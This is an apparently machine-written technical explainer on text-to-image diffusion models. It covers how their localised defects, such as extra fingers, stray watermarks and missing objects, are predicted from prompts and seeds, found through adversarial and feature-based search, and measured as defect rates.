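# Locating and repairing localised failures in text-to-image models

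## How a text-to-image model makes a picture, and what a localised failure is

A text-to-image model is a system of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. OpenAI says its own models produce 4 billion pictures a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Often a picture comes out well except in one place. For example, the light and the setting are right, but one hand has six fingers, or there is something like a photo agency's stamp in a corner.

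A defect is a visible fault in a generated picture. Someone dealing with a defect can try to predict it from the prompt, confirm that it recurs, mark it in the picture, trace it to the training data or to a part of the model, repair it, and check the repair. Finding where a defect comes from does not obviously settle what to repair, partly because "where" has several meanings. Telling them apart requires a rough understanding of how the model makes a picture.

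### From the prompt to the pixels

Given the prompt "a violinist in a red coat beside a blue door", many current systems first use a language model to rewrite it as a longer description, adding the lighting, the background and the arrangement of things. The network that draws the picture receives this description instead of the original prompt. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training such a rewriting module by cutting detailed captions down to short, colloquial prompts and teaching the module to restore the detail, then using reinforcement learning to favour rewrites that led to better pictures. MOSI.AI's *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which a general language model writes out a layout, with a rectangle assigned to each element. The rewriting stage tends to be detachable, and in *Lens* (2026), another recent system, developers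 can swap it without retraining the rest. The rewrite can therefore introduce a defect before any drawing begins. If it puts the bow in both of the violinist's hands, even the best possible drawing network will draw the bow wrong.

Next, the text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, roughly one for each word or word fragment. Earlier systems used encoders such as CLIP and T5, according to *Redirecting the Flow* (2026), while newer ones often use a full language model. The language model in MOSS-Image has about 9 billion parameters, more than the 5 billion in the network that draws the image. MOSI.AI and the Qwen Team both keep the text encoder frozen, so its weights stay fixed while the drawing network learns.

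The model draws in a compressed form of the picture called the latent. An image autoencoder compresses pictures into latents, which are smaller arrays of numbers, and can expand them back into pixels. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, a picture with three colour values per pixel becomes an array with an eighth of the height, an eighth of the width and four values at each position, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). This reduces a 512 by 512 pixel picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. Generation starts from a latent-sized array of random noise, and a number called the seed determines that noise. The same model with the same prompt, settings and seed gives the same picture, apart from small differences between machines. Changing the seed changes the picture. The defect rate of a prompt is the share of pictures that show a given defect when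 one runs the prompt with many seeds.

A network called the denoiser then turns the noise into a picture step by step. At each step, it takes in the current latent, the text vectors, and a number indicating how far the process has gone, and it estimates the noise still in the latent. The system removes some of that noise and repeats. The Qwen Team uses 40 steps in its full model and 4 in a faster version.

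Developers train the denoiser by running the process backwards. They compress a training picture into a latent $z_0$, draw random noise $\varepsilon$, and mix the two into $z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$, where the time $t$ sets the proportions. With $c$ for the text vectors of the caption, the training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,c,\,\varepsilon,\,t}\,\big\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \big\rVert^2 .$$

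Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ until the estimated noise $\varepsilon_\theta$ is, on average, as close as possible to the noise that was mixed in. In many newer models, the network instead estimates $\varepsilon - z_0$, the direction from the clean latent to the noise. *DiffDoctor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this variant. When the mixture is $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\varepsilon$, one can compute the noise from that direction, so the two estimates are equivalent for present purposes.

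The squared error is a sum over all positions of the latent, so a hand that fills one per cent of the picture supplies about one per cent of the terms. No term measures whether the hand has the right number of fingers. The objective also doesn't distinguish what is worth learning in a training picture from its flaws. Wang and colleagues attribute defects partly to this, since developers take most training pictures from the web, flaws included, and partly to the models' limited capacity. They treat this explanation as a working assumption and did not set out to test it.

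During generation, most systems run the denoiser twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and amplify the difference between the two estimates by a factor called the guidance strength. A higher value makes pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less, and a very high value also makes them look less natural.

The words reach the picture through cross-attention. Each position in the latent produces a vector called a query, and each word vector produces a key and a value. The match between a query and a key decides how much of that word's value flows into that position:

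$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV ,$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Each row of $A$ belongs to one position and shows how that position divides its attention among the words. Positions on the coat should draw on "red" and "coat". If positions on the door draw on "red" as well, one would expect the colour to end up on the wrong object.

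Older denoisers, including those in Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL, use a design called a U-Net, which has separate cross-attention layers. Most newer open models use a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and treats each patch much as a language model treats a word. In MOSS-Image and Qwen-Image-2.0, the text vectors and patches form one sequence in which every member can attend to every other, so there is no separate cross-attention layer. The part of the attention matrix that runs from patches to words serves the same purpose, but the text vectors also take in information from the picture and change from layer to layer. A method developed on a U-Net may therefore need rebuilding before it can run on a transformer.

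After the last step, the image autoencoder expands the latent into pixels. This can introduce new defects because compression loses information, and small lettering is among the first details to degrade. The Qwen Team describes a three-way trade-off between how far an autoencoder compresses, how faithfully it restores, and how easily a denoiser can learn to work with its latents. Developers also reuse each other's autoencoders. MOSS-Image and Lens both use the one from FLUX.2, so a defect that arises there could appear in both.

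### What an outsider can inspect

Qwen-Image-2.0, MOSS-Image and Lens, all published in 2026, use nearly the same components as the design above. Less is public about the best-known commercial systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, OpenAI declined to specify whether its Images 2.0 uses diffusion (the denoising process), autoregression (producing a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces text) or a mixture. Google describes its image models as "built on Gemini", its general-purpose model family, on Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page, but that description doesn't specify how they draw the picture.

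These companies do disclose a longer preparation stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning and web search before the picture appears. For its later GPT-Image-2.6, OpenAI offers developers a "complexity" setting that controls how much planning happens before rendering. The company recommends higher values for dense text and complicated layouts, but warns that these values can introduce unwanted changes. A defect may therefore also come from the planning.

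With open weights, an investigator can fix the seed, record the activity of any layer, read the attention matrices, and switch off a component to see how the picture changes. A component here is anything that can be examined or changed separately, from a single neuron to the whole text encoder. Open weights do not include the training data. MOSI.AI describes its data in some detail. It names three large public collections (ReLAION, OmniCorpus and DataComp), says it also used other public datasets, and gives the size of the corpus as about 3 billion pictures after removing duplicates and AI-generated images. The Qwen Team describes its data by category, such as portraits, posters and slides, which is of little help to someone looking for the particular pictures behind a stray watermark.

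Users of a closed model can see only its inputs and outputs. OpenAI's image tool returns the revised prompt along with the picture, which at least shows whether a mistake was already in the rewrite. Its listed options cover size, quality, file format, compression, background, and whether to generate or edit, but they do not include a seed. Users can therefore generate many pictures and count the defects, but they cannot reproduce a particular failure with only one thing changed. If the rewrite varies between runs, the prompt changes along with the noise. The sample is also filtered, because the safety checks described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* block some pictures before the user sees them. The same document lists only three broad sources of training data: the public internet, partner companies, and users and human trainers.

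### Kinds of defect

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2026) distinguish four types of structural defect in *See and Fix the Flaws*. The violinist may have a third hand (duplication) or lack a thumb (omission), her face may be warped (distortion), or her fingers may melt into the neck of the violin (fusion). They count something as a defect only if the picture contains what the prompt asked for but in a form that violates common sense, such as a dog with two noses. By this definition, they found that 5% to 36% of pictures had defects, depending on the model.

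Other defects are content that nobody asked for, and the standard example is a watermark. Wang and colleagues list watermarks alongside distorted shapes and what they call unreasonable content, such as extra limbs. The appearance of a watermark doesn't reliably show where it came from. A model may draw an agency's stamp because it saw many stamped pictures in training, but a company can also add a mark on purpose, which the training data would not explain. Clubic's *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1* reports that Google puts a visible Gemini logo in the corner of its pictures, and that users in the European Union cannot remove it.

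A picture can also fail to match its prompt, even if each object is perfectly drawn. It may show a blue coat and a red door when the prompt asked for the reverse, or leave out the door. Park and colleagues' definition excludes such cases, so a picture can pass their test and still be useless to the person who requested it.

The types of defect overlap. Park and colleagues class a sixth finger as a duplication, while Wang and colleagues class it as unreasonable content. A garbled letter is a distorted shape, but a crisp, wrong letter is a mismatch. Wang and colleagues also leave out anything that takes complex reasoning to notice, such as an object floating without support. Two studies that both report "defects" may therefore have counted different things. The type of defect also affects whether it can be marked in the image. The usual way to mark a defect is with a defect map, which gives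 each pixel a value from 0 to 1 for the confidence that it belongs to a defect. This works for an extra hand but not for a missing door, which has no pixels to mark.

### Four senses of "localised"

A failure is localised in the picture if it is confined to one region, and among prompts if only a narrow set of them triggers it. It is localised in the model if it depends on one or a few components, and in the training data if a small subset of the training pictures accounts for it. People easily confuse these senses, but none of them implies another.

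Suppose the picture of the violinist comes out with a pale agency stamp in the lower right corner. The failure is confined to a small part of the picture, but that doesn't show whether it is also confined to particular prompts, model components or training images. Landscapes and kitchens may come out with the stamp just as often. No layer of the denoiser is dedicated to the lower right corner; an attention layer, for example, applies the same weights at every position. The training images that led to the stamp may be two hundred from one agency or twenty million from all over the web.

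If the stamp instead appeared only when the prompt contained the words "press photo", the set of prompts would be narrow, but the stamp might still repeat across the whole frame, as it does on agencies' preview pictures. The link between phrase and stamp might also depend on many layers and on most of the press photographs in the corpus. Similarly, if ablating one attention head (switching it off) made the stamp disappear, that would not show that the head is specific to the stamp. The head may contribute to all lettering, including shop signs and book covers, anywhere in the frame, and its function may derive from millions of pictures.

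A failure with a small source in the training data is not necessarily small elsewhere. If a few hundred pictures from one agency cause a model to draw a watermark, each of them still adjusted weights throughout the denoiser during training, and the watermark can spread over whole frames and appear for prompts that have nothing to do with the agency. Captions also affect which prompts produce the watermark, even when the training pictures are the same. MOSI.AI keeps the watermarked pictures that earlier checks let through and has their captions mention the watermark, presumably so that the model will draw one when asked and otherwise leave it out.

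A recent case from Google shows that localising a failure in one sense can reveal little about where it lies in the others. According to Clubic, Nano Banana 2.1 fixed a fault in which patterns repeated in panoramic pictures. kv.by's *Представлена новая версия ИИ-модели Nano Banana 2.1* describes the fault as visible joins and limits it to aspect ratios of 1:4, 4:1, 1:8 and 8:1 at the two higher resolutions. That is a very narrow set of requests, although it is defined by the picture's format rather than the prompt's wording. An outsider could not tell from these conditions which component to change, or whether any training picture was at fault.

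Developers still have to act on such distinctions. The Qwen Team runs an automated system that sorts failed pictures by presumed cause. If the model seems to lack knowledge of a subject, the system gathers more training data on it. If the model misunderstood the instruction, the system adjusts the rewriting module. If the picture doesn't match human preferences, the problem is handled with further reinforcement learning. This approach assumes that a failure should be repaired where it originates.

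## Predicting from the prompt what the picture will show and whether it will fail

The Qwen Team's sorting system starts from pictures that have already gone wrong. Predicting failures in advance would save computation. If developers could tell that "a violinist in a red coat beside a blue door" was likely to come out badly, their image generator could rewrite the prompt, try another seed or warn the user before producing a bad picture.

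A picture depends on the seed as well as the prompt, so a prediction from the prompt alone can only give probabilities, such as the share of seeds that will produce a bad hand. Predicting a particular picture also requires the seed. Most researchers predict a single quality score for the whole picture, but someone dealing with a defect would rather know whether it will appear and where.

### What the seed settles

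*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) generated about 46 million pictures by running 22,512 prompts with the same 1,024 seeds on two models. These were Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) that generates a picture in a single step. A classifier trained to identify a picture's seed was right for 99.99% of the test pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 99.96% of those from SDXL Turbo, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

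The seed thus leaves a trace in nearly every picture, though it may be too faint for a person to notice. The researchers mapped which areas of the pictures the classifier relied on but could not interpret the result. They found clearer patterns when they grouped seeds by the style of their pictures. Some seeds tended to give greyscale pictures in Stable Diffusion 2.0 whatever the prompt, and others gave large white skies in SDXL Turbo. A few seeds added borders, mostly bars at the top and bottom, and seed 50 sometimes produced a photo frame.

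An unrequested border is a defect, and here it depends on the initial noise rather than the prompt. A user who kept seed 50 and rewrote the prompt might keep getting borders. Such a failure affects few seeds, even if it occurs with many prompts. The researchers saw something similar when they had a model fill in a masked part of an existing picture. With certain seeds, the model tended to insert stray lettering, which often imitated the prompt.

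Seeds also affect composition. The researchers combined 40 kinds of object with 22 modifiers, as in "a pale bowl" and "a round bowl", and measured where the object appeared, how large it was and how far away it looked. For a given kind of object, these properties depended largely on the seed and changed little with the modifier. The seed's influence seems to come mostly from the starting noise, since the researchers saw no effect on the picture when they switched seeds partway through generation. However, their sampling method, DDIM, adds no fresh noise after the start in its usual setting, so this result may not hold for methods that do.

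The researchers compared quality using FID, which measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, so lower is better. With Stable Diffusion 2.0, the best seed reached 21.60 and the worst 31.97, and the seeds ranked much the same on a second set of prompts. Choosing good seeds helped much less than this gap suggests. Drawing from 65 seeds that did well on both FID and a model of human preferences gave an FID of 19.05, compared with 19.33 for random seeds. Even the random seeds did better as a group than the best single seed, presumably because variety improves FID and pictures from one seed share a composition.

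The choice of seed makes a bigger difference when the prompt specifies a number or an arrangement. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for two objects against various backgrounds. One seed gave the right number in 14 of 16 pictures and another in 3. They picked those two seeds as illustrations, but seeds also differed in a larger test, with 480 pictures per seed that were all meant to show four objects. The accuracy of five seeds ranged from 28.3% to 41.0%. On kinds of object outside that test, the best seed scored 38.3% and the worst 17.5%.

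Their explanation is that each seed tends to place objects in the same areas, and some layouts suit a task better than others. A two-by-two grid leaves room for four objects, while a layout that crowds everything into a small area tends to lose some. When they averaged the cross-attention maps for the object's word, correct pictures showed a consistent arrangement and incorrect ones did not, which supports this explanation.

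Li and colleagues then searched 100 seeds for reliable ones. They generated 30,000 pictures of two to six objects, had a vision-language model count the objects, and kept the three best seeds for each number. On new objects and backgrounds, these seeds raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 37.5% to 43.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from prompts for three objects (43.3% to 62.5%) and four (29.2% to 39.2%), while accuracy for two and five objects fell slightly. For positions, such as "an apple on top of a hamburger", a similar search raised accuracy from 17.8% to 23.4%. PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, improved by 6 points on counts and 3 on positions. The same seed produces different noise when the latent has a different shape, so reliable seeds probably have to be found again for each model and resolution.

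Using only three seeds makes pictures more alike, so Li and colleagues also tried to teach the model the good layouts. They generated about 2,500 pictures per task from the reliable seeds and fine-tuned the model on them, changing only the weights that produce the queries and keys in the attention layers. This fits their diagnosis, since arrangement shows up in the attention maps, and they report that it worked better than training other parts. When run with random seeds, Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 48.5% of the counts right after this fine-tuning, compared with 41.8% after the same training on pictures from random seeds.

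Reliable seeds account for only part of the gain from such training. When the researchers took pictures from random seeds and corrected the captions to match what the pictures showed, accuracy on counts reached 49.2%. Combining reliable seeds with corrected captions gave an accuracy of 51.3% on counts and 36.6% on positions. The pictures also still lost variety, which the researchers measured as the share of a reference set of pictures that the model's output covers. On counts, this share fell from 76.7% to 73.9% when they restricted the seeds, and to 71.3% after the best fine-tuning.

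### What the prompt settles

Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Naïve PAINE*, compared the two influences directly. They generated 20 pictures for each of 50 prompts on four models and scored them with PickScore, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer. The average score varied a great deal from prompt to prompt, and the seeds spread the individual pictures around that average. They describe the score of a picture $I$ made from prompt $p$ as

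$$S_{p,I} = \mu_p + \zeta\,\sigma_p ,$$

where $\mu_p$ is the prompt's average, $\sigma_p$ is the spread across seeds, and $\zeta$ is a random number that stands for the luck of the noise. The prompt sets the range and the noise sets the place within it.

They also found that a noise sample's score on one prompt barely predicted its score on another. In *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, however, the ranking of seeds held from one set of prompts to the next. The two results are compatible if seeds have only a weak general tendency, which can show up in an average over thousands of prompts but not in a comparison of two prompts with 20 pictures each. This would also explain why good seeds helped so little when the researchers used them on all prompts, and more when Li and colleagues chose them for a specific task.

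### Forecasts before any drawing

Users of a closed model without a seed option can predict the result only from the prompt. *PQPP* (Poesina, Costache and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this with 10,200 prompts. Of these, 10,000 are captions of everyday photographs in the MS COCO collection, chosen to be as varied as possible, and 200 come from DrawBench, a set of test prompts for image models. SDXL and an older model, GLIDE, each made two pictures per prompt.

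At least three people rated each picture. They gave it 2 points if it showed more than half of the things in the prompt, 1 point if it showed fewer, 0 if it was realistic but unrelated, and −1 if it had notable generation defects. The majority decided whether the picture was acceptable (2 or 1) or not (0 or −1). The picture's score was the average of the majority's ratings, and the prompt's score was the average of its pictures' scores.

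A low score can therefore mean either wrong content or a deformed picture. Raters also had to choose one label per picture, so a violinist with fused fingers beside the correct door could get 2 points from a rater who looked at the content and −1 from one who looked at the hand.

The researchers then trained several predictors and measured the correlation between predicted and actual scores on 2,080 new prompts. BERT, a small language model, received only the prompt. CLIP received the prompt and the finished pictures. Another network received only the similarities between the pictures for a prompt. The last two columns of the table show the results of training a predictor on one model's scores and testing it on the other's.

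| Predictor | GLIDE | SDXL | Trained on SDXL, tested on GLIDE | Trained on GLIDE, tested on SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the prompt | −0.09 | −0.11 | – | – |
| BERT (prompt only) | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| CLIP (prompt and pictures) | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Similarity network (pictures only) | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

BERT's predictions account for about 32% of the variation in scores on GLIDE but only 8% on SDXL (these shares are the squared correlations). SDXL, the better model, may be harder to predict because it fails less often. The scores are also noisy, since two pictures are a small sample of what a prompt can produce. Even CLIP, which was given the finished pictures, reached a correlation of only 0.38 on SDXL, or about 14% of the variation, which makes BERT's result from the prompt alone look less poor.

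The weak transfer matters more in practice. It suggests that BERT had learned mainly where one model was weak, and much less about which prompts are difficult in general, so a developer would have to collect new ratings for each new model. Some difficulties may still be common to many models. Poesina and colleagues found that the low-scoring prompts often described people in a specific pose handling an object, such as a tennis racket, or groups of people doing something unusual. A prompt for a violinist is of the first kind.

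Kim and colleagues got better results from the prompt alone, though for a different target. They trained a predictor that takes the prompt and the starting noise and estimates the PickScore of the resulting picture. They trained a separate predictor for each image model, using 5,000 prompts with 20 pictures each. To predict a prompt's average score, they blanked out the part of the predictor that handles the noise. On new prompts, the rank correlation between predicted and actual averages was 0.69 for PixArt-Σ and between 0.73 and 0.74 for three other models, including SDXL.

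Averaging over 20 pictures instead of two removes much of the random variation caused by the noise, which probably explains part of the improvement over PQPP. Another part may come from PickScore taking the prompt as an input, which lets a predictor learn which prompts tend to get high PickScores without learning anything about how the pictures fail. The average error is below 4% for every model, partly because the scores lie close together. For SDXL, the averaged scores have a mean of 21.76 and a standard deviation of 1.31. If they follow a bell curve, always guessing the mean would give an average error of about 1.05, compared with the predictor's 0.64.

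When the predictor is given the noise as well as the prompt, it can also rank candidate seeds before the first denoising step. Kim and colleagues used it to pick from 100 candidates. On one set of prompts, this raised SDXL's average PickScore from 21.65 to 21.82, a small change compared with the differences between prompts, but lowered PixArt-Σ's from 21.90 to 21.82. The method did better on some other measures of preference, but these results suggest that it is hard to predict from the noise which seeds will produce better images.

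### Forecasting a specific kind of failure from the text

*Where to Look Is Not How to Fix* (Wu and Summa, 2026) addresses a narrower failure, in which an object comes out with the wrong attribute. It uses 216 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share an object and a setting but differ in how common the attribute is for that object, such as "a studio photo of a red pizza" and "a studio photo of a blue pizza".

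Their idea was to check whether the text encoder treats the prompt as the sum of its parts. They encoded the full prompt, and also the attribute ("blue"), the object ("pizza") and the setting separately. A deliberately simple model $\hat h$, fitted on the common prompts, then tried to reconstruct the vector for the full prompt from the vectors for the parts. The relative error of this reconstruction is the residual

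$$R(p_{\text{full}}) = \frac{\lVert h(p_{\text{full}}) - \hat h(p_{\text{attr}}, p_{\text{obj}}, p_{\text{ctx}}) \rVert_2}{\lVert h(p_{\text{full}}) \rVert_2 + \varepsilon} ,$$

where $h$ is the output of the text encoder and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A large residual means that the encoder has done something with this combination that the parts do not explain. The Compositional Stress Index is built from this residual, rescaled so that common prompts set the baseline. One version also uses attention patterns from inside the denoiser, so only the text version is a forecast in the strict sense.

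The index separated the rare prompts from the common ones perfectly for the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, with a ROC-AUC of 1.0. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen rare prompt gets a higher value than a randomly chosen common one, so guessing would give 0.5. A baseline that used only word frequency reached 0.79.

A perfect result on this test shows that the index separates rare prompts from common ones, but not that it predicts bad pictures, because a model may draw some rare combinations without trouble. Wu and Summa point out that they constructed the stress prompts to be rare, and they do not present the index as a general detector of failures. The result is also less impressive because they fitted the simple model on common combinations, so one would expect larger errors on others.

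The comparison with actual pictures is therefore more informative. Wu and Summa used an automatic question-answering model to check 4,320 outputs. The index predicted wrong attributes with an AUC of 0.89 and attributes bound to the wrong object with an AUC of 0.85. Among the rare prompts alone, its rank correlation with the rate of wrong attributes was 0.68. A text encoder's output therefore contains usable information about one kind of failure before image generation starts. This doesn't establish that the encoder causes the failure, and in their intervention tests, reducing the residual did not reliably improve the pictures.

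### Forecasts from the first steps

Another option is to start generating the image and stop early. This saves less computation than predicting before generation starts, but the predictor can then use the partial result, which depends on both the prompt and the noise.

In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the final picture's ImageReward, another score modelled on human preferences, from the cross-attention maps at step 5 of 25. They had noticed that when an object was going to be missing or malformed, the map for its word was often already scattered after a few steps, whereas a well-drawn object had a compact map. For one prompt that mentioned building blocks in a playroom, the map for the blocks was scattered at step 5, and the finished picture had no blocks. For models without separate cross-attention layers, they used the part of the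 attention that links words and patches.

At step 5, the rank correlation with the final score was 0.73 for SDXL, 0.76 for FLUX.1 and 0.69 for Qwen-Image. The AUC for telling pictures above the median score from those below it was between 0.84 and 0.88. Waiting until step 10 added only about 0.03 to the correlations. Cui and colleagues report a correlation above 0.8 and an AUC above 0.9 as headline results, but their main test at step 5 did not reach either figure on any model. They also selected the test pictures to cover a wide range of scores, which tends to make correlations higher than in ordinary use.

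Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used the denoiser's internal activations instead of its attention maps. They found that the picture's rough layout was visible in some layers after 20% of the steps and changed little afterwards. For each of four models, they generated 500,000 pictures and trained small networks to predict eight automatic scores. At the 20% point, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.99 for ImageReward, between 0.79 and 0.86 for PickScore, and between 0.65 and 0.70 for a score of visual appeal. They suggest that ImageReward depends mostly on layout, which forms early, while some other scores also depend on fine texture.

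A predictor can have a high correlation across many prompts and still choose poorly between seeds. If prompts differ as much as Kim and colleagues found, it can do well simply by recognising difficult prompts, which doesn't help when choosing between seeds for the same prompt. The probe of Cui and colleagues had correlations between 0.45 and 0.52 at step 1, when there is hardly any picture to judge, so these correlations may largely reflect the prompt.

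Tests of seed selection avoid this problem. When Cui and colleagues used their probe to choose the best of ten seeds, the average ImageReward rose from 0.71 to 0.82 on SDXL and from 1.02 to 1.06 on FLUX.1. Guo and colleagues report a far larger gain on FLUX.1, from 0.92 to 1.79, with only five seeds. This is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper, where choosing from ten seeds on FLUX.1 gave about 1.36 and choosing from 100 gave about 1.45. Choosing from more seeds should not lower the score, and the average without selection was nearly the same in both experiments. It is safer to rely on the smaller gains until someone explains the difference.

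The savings are easier to establish. If a system runs $N$ seeds for a fraction $\eta$ of the steps and completes only the best $K$, its cost relative to completing all of them is about

$$\eta + (1-\eta)\frac{K}{N} .$$

With five seeds, one survivor and a check after 20% of the steps, selection takes $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$ of the computation needed to complete all five pictures, a saving of 64%. Cui and colleagues measured 42.6 seconds for choosing among ten seeds and 147 seconds for completing all ten. Both comparisons assume that the user would otherwise have completed every picture. A single picture from a random seed took 14.7 seconds, so selection nearly triples the time for a user who would have accepted that picture.

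### From a low score to a named defect

Most of this evidence concerns scores, which are a poor substitute for defect rates. A sixth finger may barely lower the ImageReward of an otherwise attractive picture, and a dull composition with no defects may score badly. The exceptions cover only wrong counts and positions (Li and colleagues), wrong attributes (Wu and Summa), and borders and stray lettering (the seed study). Guo and colleagues also cite an earlier method, HEaD, which predicts missing objects from intermediate signals such as cross-attention maps. For hands, Kim and colleagues show one SDXL close-up in which their selected seed gave the right number of fingers, but a single picture can't establish a defect rate.

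In principle, one could train a probe like Cui and colleagues' on labels for a particular defect. Their network was about as accurate when they trained it on quality scores other than ImageReward. They also found that attention tended to collapse onto one region when a picture had too few objects, and to break up into several weak spots when it had too many. They based these descriptions on examples and did not test how often the patterns occur without the failure.

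Even a good probe would raise many false alarms if the defect were uncommon. Suppose it caught 80% of the defective pictures and wrongly flagged 20% of the good ones, which is roughly what a probe with an AUC of 0.88 can do. At a defect rate of 5%, the low end of the range Park and colleagues found, 1,000 pictures would include 50 defective ones. The probe would flag 40 of those along with 190 good pictures, so only about one warning in six would be right. At 36%, the high end, about two in three would be right. False alarms do little harm if the system moves on to another seed after a few steps, but they would make a warning to the user nearly useless.

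Predictions of where a defect will appear are even rarer. The seed largely determines where an object of a given kind will appear, and early attention maps show roughly where the model is placing it. This information can locate the violinist but not the fault in her hand. If an object is missing, a scattered attention map doesn't indicate a single location for the defect. A theory can use the noise and the training data to predict the pictures that some small models produce, but none of the experiments with text-to-image models tested a prediction of where a defect would appear. A developer still has to generate the pictures and inspect them to find out how often the violinist's fingers fuse, and where.

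## Confirming that a failure recurs and marking where it lies

A violinist's fingers may come out fused with only one seed, so the developer has to generate images with many seeds and count how often the fault appears. Knowing what else goes wrong also helps, because users report only the failures they happen to see, and a fault that looks specific to violinists may affect anyone holding an object.

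### Searching for failures

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) presents SAGE, a system that automates part of this work by searching for inputs that make a model leave out the main object of a prompt. Every prompt begins with "A photo of a" and the name of an object, such as "cat", and a set of image classifiers estimates whether the object is in the picture. SAGE calculates how a small change in the input would affect that estimate, then changes the input so that the classifiers are less likely to detect the object.

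SAGE can search over three kinds of input. The simplest is an extra word vector, which SAGE appends to the prompt and adjusts freely, so the vector usually doesn't match any real word. To search over real wording, SAGE has a language model propose words that could come next. It then adjusts a vector, keeping it close to the vectors of the proposed words, and adds the nearest word to the prompt. It repeats this up to ten times.

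The last kind of input is the starting noise. The signal guiding the search fades as it passes back through the many denoising steps, so the researchers added a shortcut that carries the change in the noise directly to a later step. They removed the shortcut before generating the final picture.

A search of this sort can easily end up with pictures containing a cat that the classifiers miss. In a test of 40 runs, 32.5% of the failures were genuine. Adding a classifier trained on the outlines of objects raised the share to 77.5%. Human judges confirmed that the full system succeeded in 80.7% of attempts on the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 2.1, 87.5% of attempts on word vectors and 59.8% of attempts on wording. Simpler search methods succeeded in 12.5%, 0% and 6.4%. An attempt on wording counted as a success if more than 10 of 100 pictures generated from random noise failed.

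Some of the prompts SAGE found look harmless. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually worked, but when the researchers replaced "and" with "fighting", 97% of the pictures had no cat. "Tracking" removed the cat from 96% of pictures that were also meant to show bears, and "chasing" removed it from 66% of those with a dog. SAGE also found starting noise that produced distorted pictures. Most of this noise was statistically ordinary, and nearby noise produced similar distortions, so a user could run into these failures by chance.

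Liu and colleagues looked for the causes by comparing Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DeepFloyd, which has a larger text encoder. With troublesome verbs, models that use CLIP tended to draw an attractive picture without the cat, whereas 33.2% of DeepFloyd's pictures contained every object but in a strange or distorted form. The researchers suspect the text encoder in the first case and the denoiser in the second. Because the two systems differ in more than their text encoders, the comparison can suggest where the fault lies but can't establish it.

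SAGE needs access to the model's weights and a classifier that recognises the failure. It is easy to find a classifier for cats, but harder to find one that reliably detects a sixth finger. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for failures without specifying them in advance. They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a large public collection used to train all four models they studied, and had each model generate a new picture from every caption. Then they compared the contents of the real and generated pictures.

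To do so, they ran all the pictures through DINOv2, a network that represents what a picture shows as a list of numbers, and then through a sparse autoencoder. This is a network trained to rewrite another network's activity as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a palm tree. Theirs had 32,000 features. Sparse autoencoders can learn rather different features each time one trains them, so the researchers used a variant in which every feature has to be a weighted average of real examples. For each feature $k$, they compared its average activity $\xi_k$ in the generated pictures $x'$ and the real pictures $x$:

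$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}[\xi_k(x')] - \mathbb{E}_{x}[\xi_k(x)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means that the feature is equally active in both sets. The researchers call a feature suppressed if its value is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Either cut-off corresponds to a difference of about 2.2 in average activity, which doesn't translate directly into how many times as often something appears.

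Suppressed features included bird feeders, DVD discs and the blank white areas of documents, which none of the four models reproduced. Exaggerated ones included wood backgrounds, palm trees and heavy shadows under animals. Some gaps were specific to one model. For example, only Kandinsky left out a pan that the caption called for. The values for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those for its successor 2.1, but at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. A list of weaknesses compiled for one model is thus a poor guide to another, much as Poesina and colleagues found when they tried to transfer predictions of prompt difficulty.

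Features that were rare in the real pictures tended to deviate more, and Bohacek and colleagues suggest that many of the gaps come from rare content in the training data. But they measured rarity in their own 10,000 pictures and did not retrain a model to test that explanation. A low value can also reflect a poor caption, since a model is unlikely to draw a bird feeder that the caption leaves out. The method can only find what DINOv2 and the sparse autoencoder represent. A hand with six fingers may activate a "hand" feature just as strongly as a normal one, and the comparison would then miss it.

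### Measuring a defect rate

To confirm a failure suspected from either method, the developer varies only the seed and keeps the model version, resolution, number of steps, guidance strength and any rewritten prompt fixed. It is best to choose the seeds and write down what counts as the defect before looking at any pictures. For malformed hands, this includes deciding whether to count pictures in which no hand is visible. The developer can exclude them to measure the rate among pictures with visible hands, or include them to measure the rate a user would experience.

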